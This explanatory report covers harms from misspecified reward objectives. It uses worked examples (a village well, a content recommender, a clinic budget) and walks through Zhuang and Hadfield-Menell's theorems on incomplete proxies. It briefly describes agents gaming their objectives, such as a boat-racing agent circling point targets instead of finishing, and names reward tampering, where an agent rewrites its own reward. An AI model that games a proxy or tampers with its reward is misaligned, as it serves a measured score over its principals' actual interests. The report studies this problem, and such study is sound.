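# Harms from misspecified reward objectives in sequential decision-making

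## Objectives, proxies and sequential decisions: the basic terms

Designers usually tell an artificial agent what to do by giving it an objective, a function that scores outcomes and that the agent tries to maximise. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between that function and what the designer cares about. The function may leave something out or give it the wrong weight, and an agent that maximises it can then do harm while working as designed. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt, learning too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

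The owner here is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, in this case the factory's control program. The term is broad in AI, and *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) applies it to anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats and corporations. An *attribute* is a feature of the world that the principal cares about and that has a numerical level, such as bottles ready to ship, free space in the warehouse or cash in the bank. *True utility* is the function that measures how good an outcome is for the principal, taking every attribute into account. The *proxy objective*, or *proxy*, is the function the agent actually maximises. In the factory, the proxy is the number of bottles.

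A few more terms describe how the proxy and true utility diverge. The *resource constraint* limits which combinations of attribute levels the agent can reach together. In the factory, every crate of bottles uses up glass, money and floor space. A *lower bound* is the lowest level an attribute can take; free floor space, for example, cannot fall below zero. *Sensitivity* is the gain in true utility from spending one more unit of resource on an attribute. It is high for the first thousand bottles and zero once customers have all they want. *Overoptimisation* means increasing the proxy past the point where true utility starts to fall. Wiener's factory passed that point about six months before anybody noticed. The *status-quo loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. It is large for an owner who starts solvent and ends bankrupt.

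Some objectives are complete, though few are outside games. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where a designer can assign 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to the rest. This reward includes everything the player cares about, because a queen matters only so far as it helps to win.

Making a system more capable does not correct a faulty objective. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) contrasts fatal crashes of cars under Tesla's Autopilot, which better computer vision could in principle reduce, with recommendation systems that promote polarising or addictive material because it holds people's attention. He expects a more capable recommender to cause more harm because it would be better at exploiting the difference between engaging content and good content.

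### Four ways a proxy can be wrong

A proxy may omit an attribute that its designers care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a hypothetical content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, so diversity and well-being are *omitted attributes*.

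In other cases, the proxy includes everything that matters but gives some attributes the wrong relative importance. These are *mis-weighted attributes*. The management scholar Steven Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, describes an insurance company that gave outstanding employees an annual raise of 5 per cent, nearly everyone else 4 per cent, and the grossly negligent 3 per cent. Three absences or late arrivals within six months cost an employee the whole raise. Excellent work therefore earned only one percentage point more than ordinary work, while good attendance preserved four or five. The company hoped for performance but gave it too little weight relative to attendance, and got attendance instead.

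A proxy can also reward something that usually goes along with what the principal cares about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game, using the points earned in the game as the reward. Players who race well normally collect points, but the system scored highly by spinning in circles around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

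The remaining fault is to reward a step towards a goal, usually called an instrumental goal, as if it were the goal itself. Van Roy gives an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers asked people to choose between short stretches of play, fitted a reward function to their choices and trained an agent on it. The agent climbed the ladder and stalled at the top. Van Roy's explanation is that people favour play that makes progress because they anticipate what it will lead to, but the fitted function rewarded the intermediate position itself.

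These categories overlap. An omitted attribute is arithmetically the same as one with a weight of zero, and one could also describe the boat race as an objective that omits finishing. The distinctions still matter for fixing an objective. A designer who has given an attribute the wrong weight already measures it and only needs to change the weight, but someone has to notice an omitted attribute before it can be measured. A stand-in can look faultless in all the data gathered before an agent began to maximise it.

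### Decisions over many steps

In a *one-shot* problem, the agent picks one outcome and the principal judges it. In a *sequential* problem, each action also changes what the agent can get later. The standard description of a sequential problem is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

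A small invented example shows the parts. An agent runs the pump on a village well, which is either full or low each morning.

| State in the morning | Action | Water that day | State next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Pump gently | 6 | Full |
| Full | Pump hard | 10 | Low |
| Low | Pump hard | 3 | Low |
| Low | Rest | 0 | Full |

All the transition probabilities here are 1. In a drier place, the probability that a day's rest refills the well might be only 0.7. For now, the reward is the water.

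A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, for instance "pump gently when the well is full, rest when it is low". The *return* of a policy is the reward it earns over time. One can add up the rewards of a fixed number of days, or take the long-run average per day, or discount. Discounting multiplies a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1:

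return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, ten units of water tomorrow count as 9 today, and ten units the day after count as 8.1. A constant reward r, received at every step forever, adds up to r/(1 − γ). When outcomes are random, the return is the expected value of this sum.

With a full well and γ = 0.9, pumping gently every day returns 6/0.1 = 60. Pumping hard every day returns 10 on the first day and 3 a day thereafter, for a total of 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37. Alternating between hard pumping and rest returns 10/(1 − 0.81), or about 52.6, so gentle pumping has the highest return. If the agent faced only a single day, it would pump hard, for 10 units rather than 6. At γ = 0.5, gentle pumping has the lowest return, at 12, compared with 13 for hard pumping and 13.3 for alternating. The discount factor, which sets how much the future counts, is part of the objective, and a designer can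 get it wrong like any other part.

The villagers also care about a second attribute, a stream whose level is 1 (running) on days when the well starts full and 0 (dry) on days when it starts low. The *attribute totals* of a policy, known in the technical literature as feature expectations, are the expected discounted sums of each attribute's level under that policy. At γ = 0.9, gentle pumping has totals of 60 for water and 10 for the stream, while constant hard pumping has totals of 37 and 1. If a day of running stream is worth 5 units of water to the villagers, the *true reward* each day is the water plus five times the stream's level, and the true return of a policy is its water total plus five times its stream total.

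Suppose the agent's *proxy reward* counts only water. The agent still pumps gently, so the stream still runs and the omission does no harm. Then someone fits a stronger pump, which draws 8 units a day from a low well instead of 3. Constant hard pumping now yields a water total of 10 + 0.9 × 80 = 82, against 60 for gentle pumping, so the agent switches. The stream total drops from 10 to 1. The true return is 82 + 5 = 87, compared with 60 + 50 = 110 for gentle pumping. The difference of 23 is the *regret*, the best achievable true return minus the true return of the policy that maximizes the proxy. The proxy left out the stream from the start, but this lowered the true return only after the stronger pump gave the agent a new option.

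When a problem has only two states, anyone can check its reward function by hand. The study of sequential decision problems began in economics and operations research, with algorithms that, according to Russell, could typically handle up to about a million states. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the transitions and rewards it experiences, made it possible to tackle larger problems such as backgammon, with about 10^19 positions, and Go, with about 10^170. Nobody can think through a reward for each of that many states, so designers use general rules or functions fitted to data.

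Three related problems have similar names or symptoms but fall outside this report's subject. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained on a correct reward learns to pursue something else that happened to accompany the reward in training. In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the mechanism that computes or delivers its reward, for example by rewriting its own reward function. In the statistics of reinforcement learning, "model misspecification" means that the family of models an analyst fits to the data does not contain the true one, which can happen even when the reward is correct.

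### Early statements

Wiener argued in 1960 that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He thought designers would probably one day train military machines on war games, and warned that such a machine might win on points while sacrificing national survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted.

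Kerr made this argument about people in a 1975 article that he updated twenty years later. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, so professors who must divide their time favor research. The same insurer that prized attendance judged the accuracy of its payments by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones mostly did not, so new staff soon learned to pay when in doubt. Kerr attributed such schemes partly to managers' preference for simple, quantifiable standards and partly to some parts of a job being easier to see than others. He also allowed that some rewarders are hypocrites who are getting the behavior they wanted.

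In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) disputed that the mismatch is folly. They argued that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. That is plausible for human staff, who respond to hopes as well as to pay, and Kerr himself granted that some employees will care about doing their job well whatever the reward. The defence applies poorly to an agent that only maximises its proxy, because the principal's hopes don't affect what it does.

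Stuart Russell put the worry in mathematical form in the discussion that Edge.org published alongside Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He observed that when a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. This happens often rather than always because optimisation has no effect on a variable that is unconnected to the k in the objective. The stream in the example above was safe until drying it up became a way to get more water.

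Economists and lawyers had studied a closely related problem, the incomplete contract, for decades. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance, and hardly anyone can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, compare the reasons contracts are incomplete with the reasons reward functions are misspecified. Neither the parties to a contract nor the designer of a reward function can think of every contingency, and both drafting and engineering take effort. A court cannot enforce a term that nobody can describe or verify, just as a designer cannot implement a reward that no known technique can learn. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more, much as a designer may plan to revise a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification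 is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They argue by analogy rather than from a count of cases, but the reasons they list apply even when designers are careful.

The comparison fails in one respect, as they acknowledge. A human agent has her own interests, so the contract has to give her a reason to serve someone else's. An artificial agent has only the goal its designer sets, so in principle their goals match, and conflict begins when the written goal differs from the intended one. Law and custom can also supply terms that a human contract leaves out. If a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't mention hurricanes, the parties still wouldn't expect delivery after a storm had destroyed the crop. A reward function has no similar way to fill gaps unless someone builds one in.

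## Scarce resources: why omissions and wrong weights cost something

Leaving an attribute out of an objective does damage only when that attribute competes with others for something scarce. The omission alone did not stop the village stream, which ran until the stronger pump arrived. Once a resource shared by two attributes is fully used, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering the other. If its proxy counts only one, the agent will keep taking from the other until nothing is left to take.

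Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for a general model. A state of the world is a list of attribute levels, and it is feasible if a constraint function C, which rises with every attribute, is at or below zero. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes. Suppose an agent stops in a state where some omitted attribute is above its lower bound. It could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise an included attribute. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the original state was not optimal. An agent that fully optimises the proxy must therefore push every omitted attribute down to its lower bound. This holds however much the principal values those attributes, because the proof does not use true utility.

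Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and add that the final state may still be optimal, because the principal might have given up the omitted attribute in exchange for more of the others.

### Omissions that do no harm

The proof assumes that the agent can always benefit from more of the resource, but sometimes it can't. Suppose a bakery's scheduling agent has a target of 200 loaves by eight o'clock and an oven that can bake 300 by then. The proxy omits cakes and stops rising at 200 loaves, so the agent has no reason to take oven time from the cakes or to look after them. If the owner raises the target to 300, or asks for as many loaves as possible, the agent will fill the oven with bread and leave no room for the cakes.

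Omissions can also be harmless when the attributes rise together. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of an AI system whose reasoning effort improves both the accuracy and the coherence of its answers. If an evaluator scores only accuracy, coherence still improves. Wang and Huang note that this reduces the distortion but does not remove it, as long as some unscored qualities are imperfectly correlated with the scored ones. The correlation may also hold only for familiar behaviour, as it did between points and finishing in the boat race.

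### Paying for one task out of two

Economists worked out this trade-off for human employees well before anyone applied it to AI. The standard treatment, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of teaching the basic skills on the test, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

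In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks at a private cost C. The principal receives a benefit B from the efforts but observes only noisy signals of some of them. The wage consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus rate α for each unit of measured performance, and the agent chooses the efforts that maximise pay minus private cost. If the principal can measure basic skills (task 1) but cannot measure higher-order thinking (task 2) at all, the best bonus rate is

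α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on each task, r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the test. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the marginal cost of each task rises with effort on that task, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are *substitutes* and the best bonus shrinks. When it is negative, the tasks are *complements*, so effort on one makes the other easier and the best bonus grows.

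In an invented example, a teacher with no bonus spends five hours a week on basic skills and five on higher-order thinking, and each hour of either is worth 1 to the school. If she changes her hours on basic skills by x and her hours on higher-order thinking by y, the change costs her ½x² + ½y² + ½xy. She bears no risk that the school must compensate. With a bonus of α per hour of basic skills, she adds α/0.75 hours of basic skills and cuts half as many hours of higher-order thinking.

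| Bonus per hour of basic skills | Basic skills (hours) | Higher-order thinking (hours) | Joint gain to school and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.67 | 4.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 6.33 | 4.33 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 4 | −0.5 |

A bonus equal to the full value of an hour spent on tested material does no better than no bonus, and the best bonus is half that value. If an hour of higher-order thinking were worth 2, the best bonus would be zero.

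Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that the best incentive pay is zero for a building contractor, under stronger assumptions. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor puts no effort into these. To him, an hour spent on punctuality is a perfect substitute for an hour spent on the unmeasured work, so any bonus for punctuality leads him to spend all his time on it. With a fixed wage, he is willing to work up to some limit and doesn't mind how he divides the time, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. The best linear contract therefore contains no incentive pay, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

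They conclude that a principal should reward an activity less when it competes for the agent's attention with activities that are hard to measure. They offer this as a reason incentive pay is much rarer than simpler theories predict. An employer can also use tools other than pay, such as restricting competing activities or giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. However, the model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks such as speed and quality.

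The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits the model but does not test it directly. In the electronics industry, firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. For home building, they mention a rival explanation: owners often change the design midway, which would nullify a clause about timely completion.

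Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that tying an agent's pay to something other than the principal's objective generally fails to produce the best possible behaviour, even when the agent is risk-neutral.

### What carries over to artificial agents

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to reward design. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows is difficult. They suggest that the designer may need to keep the reward for arriving quickly weak so that a less reliable reward for cooperative driving can have its full effect.

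Weakening an incentive protects unrewarded work only if the agent has some other motive to do it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without being paid extra for it, and a weak bonus protects that teaching. A pure maximiser has no such inclination. If its proxy counts only speed, halving the reward for speed changes nothing, because the same behaviour still maximises it. The designer has to weaken the reward for speed relative to another term in the objective.

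Wang and Huang model an AI system that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's own objective, drives the system's behaviour. A quality that the evaluator scores has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the evaluation and w is its true weight. An unscored quality has only (1 − λ)w. They prove that no unscored quality receives more effort than it should, and that the principal loses overall.

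When qualities differ in true weight, effort need not follow the ratio of effective to true weight. With λ at 0.5, a scored quality with w = 1 and r = 2 has an effective weight of 1.5, which is 1.5 times its true weight. An unscored quality with w = 4 has an effective weight of 2, which is only half its true weight. If the two are equally easy to produce, the unscored quality still gets more effort.

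A principal can also compensate for a hard-to-measure goal by choosing an agent who already favours it. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) argue in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* that investors who want both profit and social impact may do best to appoint a manager biased towards impact, which is harder to measure. The investors can then tie the manager's pay strongly to profit without distorting how the manager allocates resources.

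### The content recommender in numbers

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work in this principal–agent tradition. Their model has no wages, private costs or noise, so its results come from the resource constraint alone. The constraint is easiest to follow in their content recommender example, where true utility is the sum of the levels of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. The squares of these four levels can add up to at most 100, which represents users' finite attention and limited screen space.

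Because the levels are squared, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the resource than the last. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the resource, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. This makes sense as a resource limit only if the levels can't be negative, because a level of −3 would use as much as a level of 3.

By symmetry, the best allocation divides the resource equally. Each attribute gets 25 units and reaches a level of 5, for a true utility of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the agent gives each of them 50 units. Those two each reach √50, or 7.07, while diversity and well-being fall to 0. True utility is then 14.14, which is 5.86 below the best outcome.

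Whether the users and designers end up worse off than before depends on where they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a starting point with high diversity and well-being, such as a chronological feed. The table uses a made-up starting point like this and assumes the agent shifts resources evenly from the omitted pair to the counted pair.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
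|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the agent does what its designers hoped, because they start with too little revenue and engagement. Overoptimisation begins when the proxy passes 10. As the proxy gains its last 0.14, true utility falls by 1.86, which equals the entire status-quo loss. The sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). Near the third row, the agent moves resources to revenue even though a unit adds only 0.07 there and would add 0.5 to well-being.

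Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same rise and fall for every pair of attributes in the proxy. The number of attributes in the proxy matters more than which ones they are, because all four have equal weight. A proxy with one attribute ends at a true utility of 10, and one with three ends at 17.32.

### The angle between two sets of weights

A general formula covers both omissions and wrong weights. The vector w holds the true weights, and the vector v holds the proxy weights. A state s has true utility w·s (each weight times its attribute's level, added up) and proxy score v·s. The feasible states form a ball of radius R, which is 10 in the content example.

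On a ball, the state that maximises a weighted sum lies at the edge, in the direction of the weights. The best state for the principal is therefore R·w/|w|, where |w| is the length of w, and its true utility is R|w|. The agent goes to R·v/|v| instead. The true utility there is R(w·v)/|v|, which equals R|w|cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and v. Subtracting gives

loss = R × |w| × (1 − cos θ)

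In the content example, w = (1, 1, 1, 1) has length 2 and v = (1, 1, 0, 0) has length √2. Their dot product is 2, so cos θ = 2/(2√2) ≈ 0.707 and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The loss is 10 × 2 × (1 − 0.707) = 5.86, as before. Requiring levels to be non-negative changes nothing as long as no weight is negative, because both optima already have non-negative levels.

Moderate errors in the weights cause little loss here. A proxy that gives diversity and well-being half their true weight loses 1.03, compared with 5.86 for leaving them out. For small angles, the loss grows roughly with the square of the angle, so halving a small error removes about three-quarters of the loss. Leaving out something minor causes even less loss. If well-being had a true weight of only 0.1, omitting it alone would cause a loss of about 0.03. Multiplying every proxy weight by the same number causes no loss,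 since the angle stays the same.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. An agent that simply maximises its expected score needs no compensation for risk, so only distortion matters. If the set of available options is a ball, the angle between the score and the true objective fully captures distortion. Angles also matter in sequential problems, where the agent chooses among policies, but the set of available policies is rarely a ball.

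### Wrong weights when returns diminish

The content example is equivalent to a budget of 100 in which the agent spends xᵢ on attribute i and the attribute's level is √xᵢ. Each attribute therefore has diminishing returns. An attribute that gets no money contributes zero, so omitting it loses no more than the attribute was worth at its best level.

Errors in the objective do more harm when returns are logarithmic. In a hypothetical example, an agent divides a clinic's budget M between nursing and medicines. True utility is p₁ ln x₁ + p₂ ln x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts spent on each item and the true weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. Doubling spending on an item adds the same amount of utility whatever the starting amount, and utility falls without limit as spending on either item approaches zero.

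At the best division, one more pound must add the same utility wherever it goes. A further pound spent on item i adds pᵢ/xᵢ, so spending has to be proportional to the weights, and xᵢ = pᵢM. An agent with proxy weights qᵢ, also adding up to 1, spends qᵢM by the same reasoning. The loss is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢM) − Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢM) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The budget cancels out, leaving the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from p to q, a measure from information theory of how poorly one set of proportions approximates another. It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

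The table below shows the losses when the true weights are both 0.5. The last column gives the budget cut that would reduce true utility by the same amount for a correctly weighted agent. Multiplying the budget by k adds ln k to true utility, so a loss of L is equivalent to keeping a fraction e^(−L) of the budget.

| Proxy weights | Loss | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
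| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.76 | 94% |
| 1 and 0 | unlimited | all of it |

Omitting an attribute is the extreme case of mis-weighting, where its weight is zero. Each time the smaller weight falls by a factor of ten, the loss grows by a little over 1, and at zero the loss is unbounded because the logarithm has no lower bound. If the clinic had some medicines that the agent couldn't take away, the loss would be finite. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on unlimited harm likewise depends on how low an omitted attribute can go.

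Even a small inclination towards the omitted item greatly reduces the loss. If the proxy counts only nursing but the agent has Wang and Huang's mixed motives with λ = 0.9, the agent's effective weights are 0.95 on nursing and 0.05 on the omitted item, and the loss is 0.83. A designer who can measure both items but doesn't know their relative importance could weight them equally and lose at most ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the true weights are.

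### Straight-line returns

With diminishing returns, the agent divides its resources among attributes, so changing the weights shifts the outcome gradually. If both the utility and the budget are linear, the agent puts everything into the attribute with the highest weight, and the outcome jumps from one corner of the feasible set to another when a different attribute becomes the highest-weighted.

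Suppose an agent plants 100 hectares with two crops, worth 0.9 and 0.1 per hectare to the farmer. The best plan puts all the land under the first crop, for a true utility of 90. A proxy with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 greatly understates the difference in value but leads to the same plan, so it loses no utility. Omitting the second crop from the proxy also loses nothing, because the best plan doesn't include it. With proxy weights of 0.49 and 0.51, the agent plants only the second crop and true utility falls to 10. Under logarithmic returns, with the same true weights, that change in the proxy would have raised the loss only from 0.35 to 0.38. A designer who tests a linear objective by making small changes to its weights may therefore see no effect until one more small change sharply reduces utility.

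## When an incomplete objective can do unlimited harm

Leaving attributes out of the proxy caused a limited loss in the content recommender and an unlimited loss in the clinic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives an exact condition under which the harm from an incomplete proxy can exceed any amount, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

### The model

As before, a state s = (s₁, …, s_L) lists the levels of the model's L attributes, and it is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0 and no attribute i is below its lower bound bᵢ. True utility U assigns a value to every state, feasible or not. U and C are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is always better and uses more of the resource. The world starts in a feasible state.

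The principal cannot change the state herself. She gives the agent a proxy P that depends on fewer than L of the attributes and is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute it includes. The agent then moves the state continuously through feasible states. Along this path, P must get arbitrarily close to its highest feasible value or, if there is no highest value, increase without limit.

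Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise treat the agent as a black box, which may take a direct or wandering path to its destination. A result that holds for all such paths therefore holds for any algorithm that fully optimises the proxy. However, the model does not specify how fast the agent moves. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the results concern only the long run and that deriving a rate would require further assumptions about the path.

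### Where the omitted attributes end up

By Theorem 1, if the path converges to a state s*, then every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in s*.

The main step of the proof, given in the previous section, is that if an omitted attribute were above its lower bound, a small cut to it would free resources for a counted attribute and raise the proxy score. Because C is continuous, the cut always leaves room for some increase in the counted attribute. But s* must already have the highest feasible score because P is continuous, so no such improvement can exist.

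The assumption of convergence matters because an omitted attribute may not fall if the agent's path never converges. In an invented example, an agent's proxy counts only downloads, x, and omits staff time, y. Each further download uses less capacity than the one before, and the constraint is y − e^(−x) ≤ 0. Starting from (0, 0), unlimited downloads would use only one unit of capacity in total, and that unit is available at the start. The agent can therefore raise x forever, without converging, and leave y at 0, even if y could fall to −100.

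Whether the final state is bad for the principal depends on true utility, which enters only with Theorem 2.

### The condition for unlimited harm

For any level of true utility u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem *u-costly* for a given proxy if optimising that proxy is guaranteed to bring true utility down to u or below. More exactly, if the proxy P tends to its highest value along the path, the limit of true utility U is at most u. If P repeatedly approaches its highest value without converging to it, U must repeatedly fall to u or lower, or come arbitrarily close to u.

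Theorem 2 connects this property to the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u. These states are affordable and good enough, and "acceptable" is a convenient word for them. The theorem is that two statements are equivalent:

- For every u, the set of acceptable states is compact.
- For every u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a threshold B such that the problem is u-costly whenever the lower bound of k is below B.

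A set of points in ordinary space is *compact* if it is closed (it includes its own boundary) and bounded (it fits inside some finite box). The acceptable set is always closed because U and C are continuous, so it is compact exactly when it is bounded. In that case, any sufficiently large change to the world either violates the constraint on C or makes utility lower than u. The set's definition ignores lower bounds, so the set can include states that a physical minimum rules out.

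An invented example shows how this works. A warehouse agent divides a fixed number of staff hours between dispatch and maintenance. Let x and y be the hours spent on each, in hundreds per week above or below today's level. The constraint is x + y ≤ 0, and true utility is

U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y)

At today's allocation, (0, 0), true utility is −2, and no feasible allocation does better. The proxy includes only dispatch, so the agent moves hours out of maintenance until y reaches its lower bound.

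| Lower bound of maintenance | Dispatch at the end (proxy) | True utility at the end | Status-quo loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 | 1.1 |
| −3 | 3 | −20.1 | 18.1 |
| −5 | 5 | −148.4 | 146.4 |

Each unit moved raises the proxy by one, but soon also multiplies the harm by almost e (about 2.7). The set of acceptable states is compact here. If U must be at least −20, neither x nor y can be below −ln 20, or about −3.0. Since x + y ≤ 0, neither can be above 3.0.

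### Why compactness is enough

The proof that the first statement implies the second compares the highest proxy score among acceptable states with the highest among all feasible states.

1. Fix u, the proxy, an omitted attribute k and the lower bounds of all the other attributes. Collect the acceptable states that respect those other bounds. This collection is a closed part of a compact set, so it is compact too. If it is empty, every feasible state is already worse than u and there is nothing left to prove.
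2. A continuous function on a non-empty compact set has a maximum. Some acceptable state s′ therefore has the highest proxy score of all acceptable states. In the warehouse, with u = −20, s′ is (2.993, −2.993).
3. Starting from s′, lower attribute k a little and spend the freed resource on an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state is feasible if the lower bound of k leaves room for the cut. The level of k in s′ can therefore serve as the threshold B, which is −2.993 in the warehouse.
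4. The new state has a higher proxy score than s′. The highest feasible score is therefore beyond the reach of every acceptable state.
5. As the agent approaches the highest feasible score, it passes the score of s′. Every feasible state with a score above that of s′ has a true utility below u.

A lower bound of −3 is only just below the threshold of −2.993, and the warehouse accordingly ends just below −20.

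To prove the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that the acceptable set is not compact for some u. Some attribute can then rise or fall without limit across states worth at least u. They construct an incomplete proxy and a path that maximises it while repeatedly returning to such states. The construction places no lower limit on the attributes.

The condition fails if even one proxy is harmless, but other proxies may still do unlimited harm. Suppose true utility in the warehouse were 2x + y, with the same budget. Each unit moved from maintenance to dispatch would then add 1 to true utility, so a proxy that counted only dispatch would do no harm. If the proxy counted only maintenance, the agent would move units in the opposite direction, reducing true utility by 1 each time, for as long as there were dispatch hours left to take.

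### Diminishing returns and sensitivity

Checking whether a set is compact is awkward, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition on the rates at which attributes trade off. The sensitivity of attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The numerator is the true utility gained from a little more of the attribute, and the denominator is the resource it uses.

By Proposition 1, the acceptable set is compact for every u if three conditions hold:

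- each attribute's sensitivity never increases as its level rises, and tends to zero;
- U and C are *additively separable*, meaning that each is a sum of functions of one attribute apiece;
- ∂C/∂sᵢ is always at least some fixed positive number η.

The condition on sensitivity covers two kinds of diminishing returns. Each additional unit of an attribute may add less utility than the last, or it may use more of the resource. The warehouse has the first kind. Its sensitivities, e^(−x) and e^(−y), fall as the attributes increase, while one more unit of either attribute always uses one unit of the resource. When dispatch reaches 3 and maintenance reaches −3, the agent loses utility at a rate of 20.1 per unit of resource taken from maintenance and gains it at a rate of 0.05 per unit added to dispatch.

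To prove the proposition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a feasible state and follow a straight line outwards. If no attribute falls along the line, C grows without limit and the line leaves the feasible region. If some attributes fall while others rise, utility's sensitivity to the rising attributes shrinks towards zero, while its sensitivity to the falling ones stays the same or grows. Beyond some point, each unit of resource moved reduces utility by at least a fixed amount, so U eventually drops below u.

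This argument has a gap, because a set can be unbounded even if every ray eventually leaves it. One example is the strip of points within one unit above or below the parabola y = x². The proposition is still true. Measuring each attribute by the resource it uses, rather than in its own units, turns the constraint into a sum. It also makes U a sum of concave functions, because sensitivities never increase. The acceptable set is therefore convex, and every unbounded closed convex set contains a ray, so checking rays is enough in these units.

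The conditions in Proposition 1 are sufficient but not necessary. In the clinic, let each attribute be the logarithm of the money spent on an item. When spending is close to zero, doubling it costs almost nothing, so the condition involving η fails. The acceptable set is still compact, because neither logarithm can exceed that of the whole budget, and so neither can fall very far without true utility dropping below u. Theorem 2 therefore covers the clinic's unlimited loss.

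### How far an attribute can fall

The harm is "unlimited" in the sense that a low enough lower bound would bring true utility down to any level, however low. Theorem 2 guarantees this, but it does not guarantee that the actual bound is that low. In the warehouse, each lower bound gives a finite loss. If today's maintenance is 300 hours a week, the bound is −3 and true utility falls no further than −20.1.

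Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list two key criteria, compactness and a sufficiently low bound. An earlier draft, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), has the same threshold B in its theorem but names only compactness as the key criterion. The published text also keeps the draft's claim that the agent's states become "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which is too strong for any problem in which the omitted attributes have fixed floors and the path converges. In a podcast interview with Imbue (2021), Hadfield-Menell put it more carefully, saying that optimising a fixed proxy either drives certain features to a minimum or, if the system hits no environmental bounds, drives utility down without limit.

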